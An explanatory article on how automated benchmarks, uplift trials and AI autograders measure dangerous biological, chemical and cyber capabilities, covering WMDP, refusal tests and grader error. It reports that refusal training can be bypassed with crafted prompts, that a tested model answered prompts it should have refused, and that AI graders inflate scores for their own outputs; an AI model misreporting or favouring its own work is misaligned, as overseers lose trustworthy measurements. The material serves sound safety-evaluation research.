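# What automated benchmarks can and cannot show about harmful AI capabilities

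## What an automated benchmark of harmful capabilities is

An automated benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks called items. Software marks the answers and produces a score that people can compare across models. Most benchmarks measure ordinary skills such as mathematics or programming. A smaller group covers knowledge and skills that could help someone do serious harm, especially by making a biological or chemical weapon or by breaking into computer systems. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too.

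Developers cannot safely test a harmful capability directly, for example by letting someone try to build a weapon with a model's help, so benchmarks measure something safer that should go along with the capability. Evaluators call this a proxy. How informative a score is depends on how closely the proxy tracks the harmful capability and how well the benchmark measures the proxy.

### Items, answer format, grader and score

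One example of a harmless item is the question "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?", with the options A oxygen, B nitrogen, C argon and D carbon dioxide. The answer key lists B as correct. The answer format is multiple choice with one right option. The grader is a few lines of code that compare the model's letter with the key, and the score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right.

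A question's format affects how easily a model can guess the answer and how the answer is graded. In a multiple-response question, the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Four statements allow 15 possible non-empty selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 25% for the gas question. With ten statements, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. Free-text answers have to be read to be graded, usually by a second AI model (an autograder) that applies written marking criteria (a rubric).

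Benchmark items can be tasks instead of questions. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's model on forty "capture-the-flag" challenges. These are security puzzles in which the solver attacks a deliberately weak program or server to find a hidden string, and the grader only has to check the string. Evaluators call a task like this agentic when the model works through it over many steps, running commands as it goes.

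### Red-teaming and uplift trials

Expert red-teaming is another way to look for dangerous abilities, besides benchmarks. Specialists probe the model themselves, adjust their prompts based on its responses, and judge the results using their own knowledge. Amazon's security staff did this with Nova Premier, prompting it over multiple turns to see whether they could get it to produce malware that evades detection.

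An uplift trial measures people instead of the model. One group works with the AI, a comparison group works without it, and the difference in what they achieve is the uplift. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from a Washington think tank, describes two such trials. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people did laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models did not significantly change how many completed several stages of it.

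Some evaluations sit between these categories. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that Amazon brought in, put 120 fixed prompts to Nova Premier, much as a benchmark would, but three human experts scored each answer. The developer Reflection, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes an "uplift trial" in which ten novices used its model Beam and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. Nobody worked without AI. A trial like that can show which model helped more, but not how much either helped compared with a search engine. (The median score was zero in both groups, so it did not show much about the first question either.)

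In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg counted the biological-risk evaluations that companies had published for their recent models. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

Those percentages come from small numbers of evaluations: four out of ten for Claude Opus 4, two out of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four out of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and Berg used a narrow definition that covers only closed-ended questions with automatic marking. Including one further OpenAI test, which had free-text answers and an autograder, would raise OpenAI's share to 75%. The count fairly describes three releases in mid-2025, but all three companies have released newer models since. It also gives every test equal weight, regardless of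 its role in the company's decision.

### Capability and willingness

Whether a model can do something is a separate question from whether it will do it when asked. A model may know a hazardous fact but decline to give it, or answer every request but get the facts wrong. Evaluators care about what a model can do even when it refuses harmful requests, because refusals are not very secure. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that attackers can get past refusal training with specially constructed prompts.

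Reflection tested willingness and capability separately. For willingness it used BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, of which a model should refuse 398 and answer 144. A jury of three AI models decides only whether each response was a refusal, so right and wrong answers both count as non-refusals. Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts it should have refused and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. These figures don't show how much biology Beam knows.

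It is easy to mistake a model's unwillingness for inability, and Amazon's cybersecurity results may be an example. Nova Premier did better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on questions about security but no better on capture-the-flag challenges. Krishna and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's extra knowledge had not made it better at carrying out attacks. Yet in one of the challenges they examined in detail, Amazon's content filters cut the model off before it could finish its exploit, and they suspect that safety training explains several of the other failures. If they are right, the flat score partly measures willingness, and the same model might score higher without its filters.

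The Nemesys exercise measured whether Nova Premier answered a prompt separately from how accurate its answers were. The model refused 17% of the 120 prompts outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as prompts it definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy.

### WMDP, from question to score

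The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is public, so one can follow the process from the writing of a question to a number in a company's report. It has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues, a consortium of academics and technical consultants, spent more than $200,000 on it.

The team began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model might help. Specialists then wrote questions that an attacker could run into along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team then dropped any question that experts thought gave away sensitive information. In biology and chemistry, two more specialists reviewed every question for the same purpose. Outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export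 controls.

This filtering is why the name contains the word "proxy". Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three bands, from general textbook science through specialist knowledge to instructions for weapons. WMDP draws on the middle band. Its questions cover what a person would need to know before the dangerous part (precursors), topics closely related to it (neighbours) or single pieces of it (components).

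The team had one way to check whether the middle band tracks the dangerous one. It had removed 122 biology questions from the set as too sensitive and kept them private. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after the team removed hazardous knowledge from the model. This supports using the public questions in place of the withheld ones, but the evidence comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, and the private questions had the same writers and format as the public ones. The comparison does not test whether scores on either set track the ability to make anything.

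The WMDP benchmark was also meant to support work on "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers who wanted to work on this had no public measure of success. Li and colleagues devised a method that lowered scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions nearly to the level of guessing while preserving most general knowledge, although introductory virology and computer security survived less well. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities, so they offered the chemistry questions for measurement only. Ho and Berg suspect that the focus on unlearning is why many WMDP questions read like a science quiz. Some questions are also flawed because a model can pick the right option through a shortcut.

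Scoring works as follows. The model receives the question, the four options and the cue "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software looks at just four of these, the letters A to D, and takes the most probable one. In symbols, the recorded answer to a question $q$ is

$$a(q) = \arg\max_{c \in \{A, B, C, D\}} P(c \mid q)$$

where $P(c \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to the letter $c$ after reading the question. (Reflection compares the logarithms of these probabilities, which picks out the same letter.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives A 0.20, B 0.45, C 0.15 and D 0.05, and leaves 0.15 for everything else. The software records B. If the key is B the model earns a full point, exactly as it would have with 0.99 on B. Even if the likeliest continuation of all were the opening of an apology, the software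 would still read off a letter, so a model cannot refuse a test run in this way. It also cannot reason its way to an answer first, which probably costs some models a few points.

In July 2025, Krishna and colleagues reported that Nova Premier's accuracy was 0.84 on the biology questions and 0.66 on the chemistry questions. Those scores were 2 and 3 percentage points higher than Nova Pro's. On the 408 chemistry questions, 3 points is about a dozen more correct answers.

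Reflection used only the chemistry set from WMDP. Beam scored 62.4%, and the open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection cautions that the test's forced-choice questions measure knowledge, not whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could combine what it knows to carry out a task with many steps. It adds that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability". Beam's 62.4% and Nova Premier's 66% are comparable only if both teams determined the models' answers in the same way.

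### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing will get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. Because of this chance level, raw scores overstate how much a model knows.

Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score $s$ is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

For a score of 60% this gives $k = 0.35/0.75$, or about 47%. Out of 100 questions, the model answers 47 correctly from knowledge and guesses at the other 53, getting about 13 of those right by luck, for a total of 60. The same correction turns Nova Premier's 84% in biology into 79%, its 66% in chemistry into 55%, and Beam's 62.4% into 50%. It keeps the models in the same order and widens every gap between them by a third.

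Test-takers, human or otherwise, often know enough to rule out some options, so the assumption that a model either knows the answer or has no idea is weak. If a model could always eliminate two of the four options on the questions it didn't know, it would guess correctly half the time, and a score of 60% would mean that it knew only 20% of the answers. The 47% figure therefore depends on a simple assumption about guessing, and the true figure could be quite a bit lower.

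### Thresholds and expert baselines

Scores inform decisions through thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer has committed to adding safeguards or holding a model back. These thresholds are mostly defined in words, so Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons doesn't correspond to any accuracy on WMDP. It is met when a model gives expert-level interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public sources and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Amazon used its benchmark results to guide the Nemesys exercise, whose experts concluded that Nova Premier had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the threshold in biology, and the company judged the model safe to release.

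Other developers set their thresholds differently. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk, which sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

Reflection rated Beam's chemical risk "Limited", which under its framework means that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The chemistry score therefore mattered mainly for how it compared with other models' scores. A drawback of this relative standard is that it loosens as other developers release more capable models, so a new model can be rated Limited with a score that would have stood out a year earlier.

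The other common comparison is the expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same items. Reflection reports one for each of four SecureBio tests. The first three in the table use multiple-response questions, which partly explains the low expert scores. The fourth uses free-text answers.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% |
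| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% |

These comparisons are less exact than they look. On the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, for example, the experts answered only questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while Beam answered every question. On the human pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 models that Reflection compared scored 48.3%, against the experts' 31%, so the expert baseline no longer helps to distinguish one model from another.

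Companies can also act without concluding that a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Ho and Berg recount that Anthropic had decided it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was capable enough to require them, though it had not established that it was.

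## How automated grading makes testing scalable

Developers face decisions like Anthropic's with each new model, so they need tests they can afford to repeat. Asking a model questions is cheap, but marking its answers can be expensive when it takes a lot of judgement.

### Four ways to mark an answer

Exact match, the simplest method, marks an answer correct only if it is identical to the key. It suits multiple-choice tests such as WMDP but works badly when there are several ways to write the right answer. If the key to "What is the boiling point of water at sea level?" is "100 °C", it rejects "100 degrees" and "one hundred Celsius".

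Some software compares answers more loosely, for instance by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), points out that such measures often miss meaning. "Heat the milk before adding the culture" and "add the culture before heating the milk" share almost all their words, but only one is good advice.

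A program check tests whether an answer works, however it is worded. Coding benchmarks run the model's code on inputs with known outputs, and in capture-the-flag challenges the grader checks for the hidden string. A solution the test's author never thought of still earns the point. This method works only when a computer can check the result, and no computer can run a written laboratory plan to see whether the experiment would succeed.

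To grade free text, evaluators use a second AI model as a classifier that answers one narrow yes/no question about each response. Reflection used a jury of three models this way to judge whether Beam had refused a prompt. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), a harmless example, has models explain jokes and uses a classifier to check whether each explanation covers a given essential element of the joke.

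An autograder with a rubric is the most flexible of the four methods because it marks on a scale, so a partly correct answer can earn partial credit. Evaluators use it for questions that ask for a laboratory protocol, which has many acceptable versions. This method also leaves the most room for two markers to disagree.

### One answer from question to mark

In this invented example, the question is "How can I make yoghurt at home from a litre of milk?", and an expert has written a rubric with five criteria worth one point each. The reply from the model under test is: "Heat the milk until it steams, then let it cool until it feels just warm. Stir in two spoonfuls of live yoghurt. Leave the bowl in a warm place overnight and put it in the fridge in the morning."

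The software pastes the question, the rubric and the answer into a template and sends the whole text to the grading model. The instructions in the template might read: "Take the criteria one at a time. Quote the words that meet the criterion, or write 'missing'. Give 1 point if the answer covers it in similar detail, otherwise 0. Accept paraphrases. Finish with the total." The grading model could then return this:

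| Criterion | Words in the answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Heats the milk to at least 80 °C | "until it steams" | 0 |
| Cools it to about 45 °C before adding the culture | "until it feels just warm" | 1 |
| Adds live yoghurt or a starter culture | "two spoonfuls of live yoghurt" | 1 |
| Keeps the mixture warm for at least five hours | "in a warm place overnight" | 1 |
| Chills the finished yoghurt | "in the fridge in the morning" | 1 |

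A few lines of code extract the total from the reply and record 4 out of 5, or 0.8. The first two marks took some judgement. The grader withheld the mark for 80 °C because milk steams well below that temperature, but it accepted "just warm" for 45 °C. A stricter marker would have given 3 and a more generous one 5, and the rubric doesn't determine which score is right.

The phrase about similar detail follows a sample prompt in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how developers report their chemical and biological tests. In that prompt, the autograder compares each step of a model's protocol with the closest step in a reference protocol and gives a point if the two match in content and detail.

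Benchmarks differ in how they turn criteria into a score. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a 2026 benchmark from OpenAI, has 750 life-science research tasks with about 25 criteria each. Some criteria carry more points than others. An answer's score is the share of the available points it earns, and the pass mark for each task is 70%.

The UK's AI Security Institute arranged its rubrics in ascending levels. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a test in which a model writes instructions for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without the change spreading to other plants. The autograder works up from level 0 towards level 10 and stops at the first level where the answer misses a requirement. A score of 5 or more means the plan is "feasible", because nothing essential is missing. Missing one requirement at a low level can hold an otherwise excellent plan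 at 2, so the autograder also adds up partial credits for everything the plan gets right.

### The argument for scale, and what marking costs

The case for autograders has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Expert marking is the bottleneck in free-text testing.
2. An autograder agrees with experts closely enough to take their place.
3. Evaluators who use one can therefore afford many models, many items and repeated runs.

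The amount of marking supports the claim about the bottleneck. LifeSciBench's rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, and Liu and colleagues tested five models, so even one answer per task from each model requires 95,100 separate judgements. At 30 seconds each, a scientist would need almost 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks, to make them.

Dev and colleagues put prices on a smaller job. They paid non-experts $60 an hour to mark two sets of answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mark the same material. For 48 biology answers, a person took four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost about $0.16. For 47 school essays the figures were five hours and $300 against 10 seconds and $0.19. The autograder was roughly 1,500 times cheaper on both sets. At the rates of a crowd-work platform, which come to $15.98 an hour with fees, it would still have been about 400 times cheaper. (The report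 prints 726 times for the essays, but its own figures of $79.90 and $0.19 give about 420.)

Biologists with doctorates would presumably cost more than these markers did, so the saving over experts is probably even larger. But the comparison leaves out the cost of preparing an autograder. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed expert marks were already available to check the autograder against.

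Setting up an autograder can take a lot of expert time. For *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, researchers wrote a rubric for each question, marked one response to each by hand and had a second researcher check the marks. They then kept rewording the criteria until the autograder's agreement with the human marks stopped improving. Pencharz and colleagues also had to revise their rubric and grading prompt several times. They found that little of this work carried over to a new task and describe their approach as difficult to scale for that reason.

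Suppose that tuning and checking an autograder costs $F$ once, that a human marker costs $h$ per answer and that the autograder costs $a$ per answer. The autograder becomes the cheaper choice when the number of answers $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{F}{h - a}.$$

Grading a biology answer costs $5 at the non-experts' rate and a third of a cent with GPT-4.1. If the autograder cost $10,000 to set up, a figure invented for illustration, it would pay for itself after about 2,000 answers. Hiring people would be cheaper for someone who wants to test one model once on 48 questions. A team that runs the same 48 questions ten times on every new model would save money with the autograder by the fifth model.

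### RAND's two studies of agreement with experts

In biology, RAND has tested the other premise, that autograders agree with experts. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models knowledge questions and asked them to write protocols for common laboratory techniques. The autograder gave its highest scores to GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3. In preliminary checks, it marked answers as well as human experts using the same rubrics.

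Persaud and colleagues wrote that firm conclusions would need a more rigorous study of the autograder's accuracy. They also listed problems with the rubrics, including how to handle the order of steps. The yoghurt rubric has this weakness too, because an answer that said to chill the mixture first and keep it warm afterwards could still get all five points.

Dev and colleagues' 2026 report is a larger test. It compares five grading methods, each with up to five grading models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku), on four sets of answers that experts had already marked:

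- PERSUADE has 235 persuasive essays by school pupils, marked from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench has 596 responses by 24 AI models to harmful requests. Three people judged whether each response complied, which gives a mark from 0 to 3.
- BioTAQ has 48 answers to questions about biology techniques, from Persaud and colleagues' work. Three biologists with doctorates marked each answer against a list of 1 to 22 items.
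- TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software interface, which biologists marked from 0 to 6. Seven models made ten attempts each.

The measure of disagreement is the normalized mean absolute error. For each answer, one takes the gap between the autograder's mark and the experts' mark, ignores its direction, and divides by the width of the marking scale. The error is the average over all answers:

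$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i - e_i|}{R_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the autograder's mark for answer $i$, $e_i$ is the experts' mark and $R_i$ is the width of the scale. If the experts gave the yoghurt answer 5 out of 5 and the autograder gave it 4, the error on that answer would be 0.2, while perfect agreement would give 0.

The simplest method, "single rubric", puts the instructions, the experts' rubric and the answer into one prompt. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with an invented expert persona and worked examples. The list-of-items method checks each criterion in a separate call and adds up the results. In criteria decomposition, a model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. DSPy is a software framework that searches for the prompt wording with the lowest error on a practice set. The table gives the errors with GPT-4.1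 as the grader. Dashes mark combinations without a result.

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

With a single rubric, GPT-4.1's grades were off by an average of 1.2 points on a ten-point BioTAQ question, about 0.3 points on HarmBench (scored from 0 to 3), and a little over 0.2 points on TwistDNA (scored from 0 to 6).

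More elaborate methods often made the marks less accurate. On HarmBench, metaprompting and DSPy more than quadrupled the error. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted its prompts too closely to the practice answers, which an AI model had written because expert-marked ones were scarce. On BioTAQ, the four methods' results were too similar to rank using only 48 answers.

Marking one item at a time helped weaker graders on BioTAQ, where it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark built on detective cases, the researchers tried several grading prompts for GPT-4.1 and chose one that included a rubric written by a language model. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 agreed with human markers almost as well as they agreed with each other.

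The single rubric's error of 0.038 on TwistDNA needs a baseline for comparison. DSPy produced an error of 0.188 on the same set with four different grading models, and the detailed test results for all four are identical. Graders that gave every log the same mark, regardless of its content, would produce that pattern. If that is what happened, 0.188 is roughly the error a grader can get on this set without reading the logs, and the single rubric cut it by four-fifths. That is still a good result, though less striking than 0.038 looks on its own.

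Dev and colleagues compared the autograder with non-experts, though comparing one expert's marks with another's would also be useful. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology marked all 48 BioTAQ answers, and three administrative assistants marked 47 essays each. The non-experts' error on BioTAQ was 0.187, and GPT-4.1's was 0.120.

That gap is weaker evidence than it seems. In the strictest analysis, which allows for differences between individual markers, the autograder's advantage on BioTAQ shrank to 0.015 and was not statistically significant. By the report's calculation, the pilot could reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 or more. The 0.03 advantage on the essays was statistically significant, but it was also smaller than the pilot was designed to detect. Dev and colleagues call the comparison small and preliminary, and advise developers to check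 an autograder against specialists before relying on it.

The BioTAQ result is also limited because all 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and weak model by current standards. A weak model's answer probably leaves out whole items, which an autograder can easily spot. The best current models write long, fluent answers that may be wrong in only one detail. BioTAQ doesn't show whether an autograder would agree with experts on such answers.

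### Agreement on stronger models' answers

The UK institute's petunia task offers some evidence on this from late-2024 frontier models. The autograder judged 86% of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview to be feasible. Two human experts re-marked a small sample of the plans that the autograder had called feasible and downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that a plan used a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries a new gene into the plant) where the rubric required a named one, an error the autograder tended to accept.

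The sample contained only plans that the autograder had passed, so it could reveal marks that were too high but none that were too low. The experts also kept to the rubric when they might have been more forgiving. Pencharz and colleagues wonder whether naming the vector matters much to the plan's chance of success. They report that the autograder's marks correlated strongly with experts' after repeated tuning, but also that such problems tend to surface as new generations of models write more detailed answers. An autograder tuned on last year's answers may therefore need retuning.

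Evidence from outside biology is more encouraging, at least for narrow yes/no decisions. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* checked its classifier against 300 expert judgements of explanations by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in the first half of 2025. The classifier was right 92% of the time. It accepted 15% of the elements that an explanation had missed and rejected 7% of those it had covered, so it tended to be lenient. Although the classifier was itself GPT-4o, it did not noticeably favour GPT-4o's explanations.

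Longer answers are harder to mark. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) covers reports by "deep research" agents, which search the web and write up what they find. It measures agreement between automated and human graders with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each possible verdict equally, so a grader gains little by always choosing the most common one. The best automated graders reached 0.72 to 0.76 when they could only mark a criterion as met or unmet. When they could also award partial credit, agreement fell by about 20 points. Even with yes/no marks, agreement was at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between humans.

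*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) checked automated scores against human scores on only ten answers and reports a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. If that figure rests on ten pairs of scores, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The human markers also called 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, but they had seen the scores first, and it is easier to accept a score than to arrive at the same one independently.

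Liu and colleagues say that independent experts re-marked a sample of LifeSciBench responses, but their paper only lists the measures of agreement and gives no values for them. With those values, LifeSciBench would probably be the best test in biology, since its answers come from 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

So autograders agree with experts reasonably well on short yes/no decisions and on weak models' answers. Among these studies, only the petunia check reports a result for long biology answers by frontier models, and that result was unfavorable to the autograder. STREAM asks developers to state whether they validated an autograder, how closely it agreed with the human markers, how many markers there were, and what qualifications they had. Readers of a model report also need to know which model wrote the answers in the validation sample.

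### More models, more items and more runs

An autograder that is accurate enough for the purpose lets evaluators test at a larger scale. For example, the US standards agency NIST ran 22 frontier models on three popular benchmarks in a study of how to analyse benchmark results. Automated grading also lets evaluators use the same grader for every model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to keep the rubric and grader constant so that differences in scores reflect the answers and not the marking.

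More items make a score more precise. If a model has a probability $p$ of passing each of $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 48 items and under 2 points with 750, so a five-point lead on the shorter test could easily be due to chance.

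Automated grading also makes it practical to grade the same answer several times. Pencharz and colleagues ran their autograder ten times on each petunia plan and took the median score, so a single grading error had little effect. Repetition can't correct a grader that consistently scores too high.

The International Network warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score, even when those are only a proxy for the ability they care about. It recommends checking automated marks against human ones on a representative sample, and using automated tests as a baseline or first screen alongside periodic human review. Pencharz and colleagues do something similar by sending experts up to five of the plans that the autograder passed for each task. This saves the experts' time for the plans that would matter most if they were right, but nobody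 rechecks the plans that the autograder failed, some of which may be sound.

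## When the grader is wrong or the model refuses

An autograder's random errors make some marks too high and others too low, so on a graded scale they largely cancel over many items. A systematic error pushes the marks in one direction for every answer of a certain kind, such as long answers or answers the grader itself generated. Adding more items doesn't cancel this error, but it does make the wrong score look more precise.

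### Measured biases

The choice of grader can affect results far more than random error does. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight AI models sort the same 900 answers to harmful requests into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. The number of answers marked compliant ranged from 9 to 223, depending on the grader. When the three smallest models graded everything three more times with some randomness switched on, each one's count moved by at most three.

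On a second set of 900 answers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B found no compliant answers, while the reference grader found 128. The two still agreed on 78% of the set because most of the answers were plain refusals. Anyone who looked only at that agreement figure would have trusted the small grader and concluded that the tested model was safe. Bin Safi attributes the errors to framing. Small graders treated a disclaimer, for example, as a sign of evasion and overlooked the content that followed it. The reference grader was also an AI model and could be wrong, but human annotators found even more compliant answers than it did. Counting the answers the small grader put in each category would have exposed the problem with no extra work.

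Graders can also favour their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins had 12 models judge whether computer programs passed tests whose true results were known. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly record a pass if it had written the program itself as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts right, so high overall accuracy can hide a strong bias. The gap probably isn't only due to a good programmer's mistakes being harder to spot, since the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four bands of difficulty.

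On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B raised its own by almost 11. Those figures are less certain because the reference was a majority vote of five AI graders. The Llama models showed no such bias on this test. Pombal and colleagues found that using a panel of graders from different developers reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and that the bias was larger for longer answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models that reason before answering can also show this bias.

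Researchers can test for a grader's bias by changing one feature of an answer and grading it again, as in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). In *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous science questions, Li, Xiong and colleagues did this for 200 questions. Padding the answers with invented steps and citations made them longer and more scholarly-looking, but raised no grading method's average score by more than about 5%. Adding safety warnings without changing the content sharply lowered the scores given by StrongREJECT, a published method for grading answers to harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. The evidence that graders respond to a cautious or confident tone is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reward length itself.

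Graders' accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. A flawed laboratory protocol is probably closer to the financial advice, since its wording doesn't reveal the flaw.

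### How grading errors move a score

Suppose that a grader accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers (its true-accept rate) and a share $f$ of the wrong ones (its false-accept rate). If a share $t$ of the model's answers is really correct, the share that the grader accepts is

$$r = s\,t + f\,(1 - t).$$

The first term counts the correct answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers that it accepts. The table shows how a grader with $s$ = 95% and $f$ = 10% would mark 100 answers.

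| True rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 9 | 18.5% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 5 | 52.5% |
| 90% | 85.5 | 1 | 86.5% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed score is too high when the true rate is below $f/(f + 1 - s)$ and too low when it is above. For this grader, the threshold is two-thirds. Even random mistakes distort the score. When nearly every answer is wrong, nearly all of the grader's mistakes are wrong answers marked as correct, so there are few mistakes in the other direction to cancel them out.

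An error of 2.5 points at a true rate of 50% is unlikely to change anyone's decision. But evaluators often want to use a low score to rule out a danger, and the same grader is close to useless for that. A model that never succeeds scores 10%, so evaluators could not use the raw score to show that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time, however many questions they asked. At a true rate of 10%, the model scores 18.5%, and nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. An evaluator who knows that the grader is lenient might dismiss the whole score as noise, including the real successes.

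A strict grader is more dangerous, since its errors make a model look safer than it is. If it accepts half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, a true rate of 10% is measured as 5%. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of the 128 compliant answers in Bin Safi's second set as compliant, so using it as the grader would have given a rate near zero however often the tested model complied.

### Undoing the distortion

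Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

$$t = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

An observed 18.5% becomes (0.185 − 0.10)/0.85, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. To use it, evaluators estimate $s$ and $f$ from a sample of answers that experts and the autograder have both marked. Dividing by $s - f$ magnifies any error in those estimates, so the correction becomes unstable when a grader barely distinguishes good answers from bad.

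Lee and colleagues describe a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and reports a score of 30%. The corrected score is zero, because this grader would report 30% even if every answer were wrong. They say that about 200 expert-marked answers would narrow the 95% confidence interval to under 10 points, but their printed formula gives about 13 points for 200 answers split evenly between correct and wrong. Getting below 10 takes about 360. For the grader in the table, 200 such answers would put the model's true rate between about 2% and 15%, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

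When scores are low, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-accept rate, so most of the answers that experts mark should be wrong ones. In the 18.5% case, under the rule that Lee and colleagues derive, experts would mark roughly six wrong answers for every correct one.

The experts could also mark 200 randomly chosen answers from the model themselves, without the autograder. At a true rate of 10%, that gives an interval of about 6% to 14%, and the corrected autograder wouldn't be more precise even with the best split of the sample. Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on human votes between chatbots. None of seven AI graders beat direct human marking for the same number of human judgements, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set.

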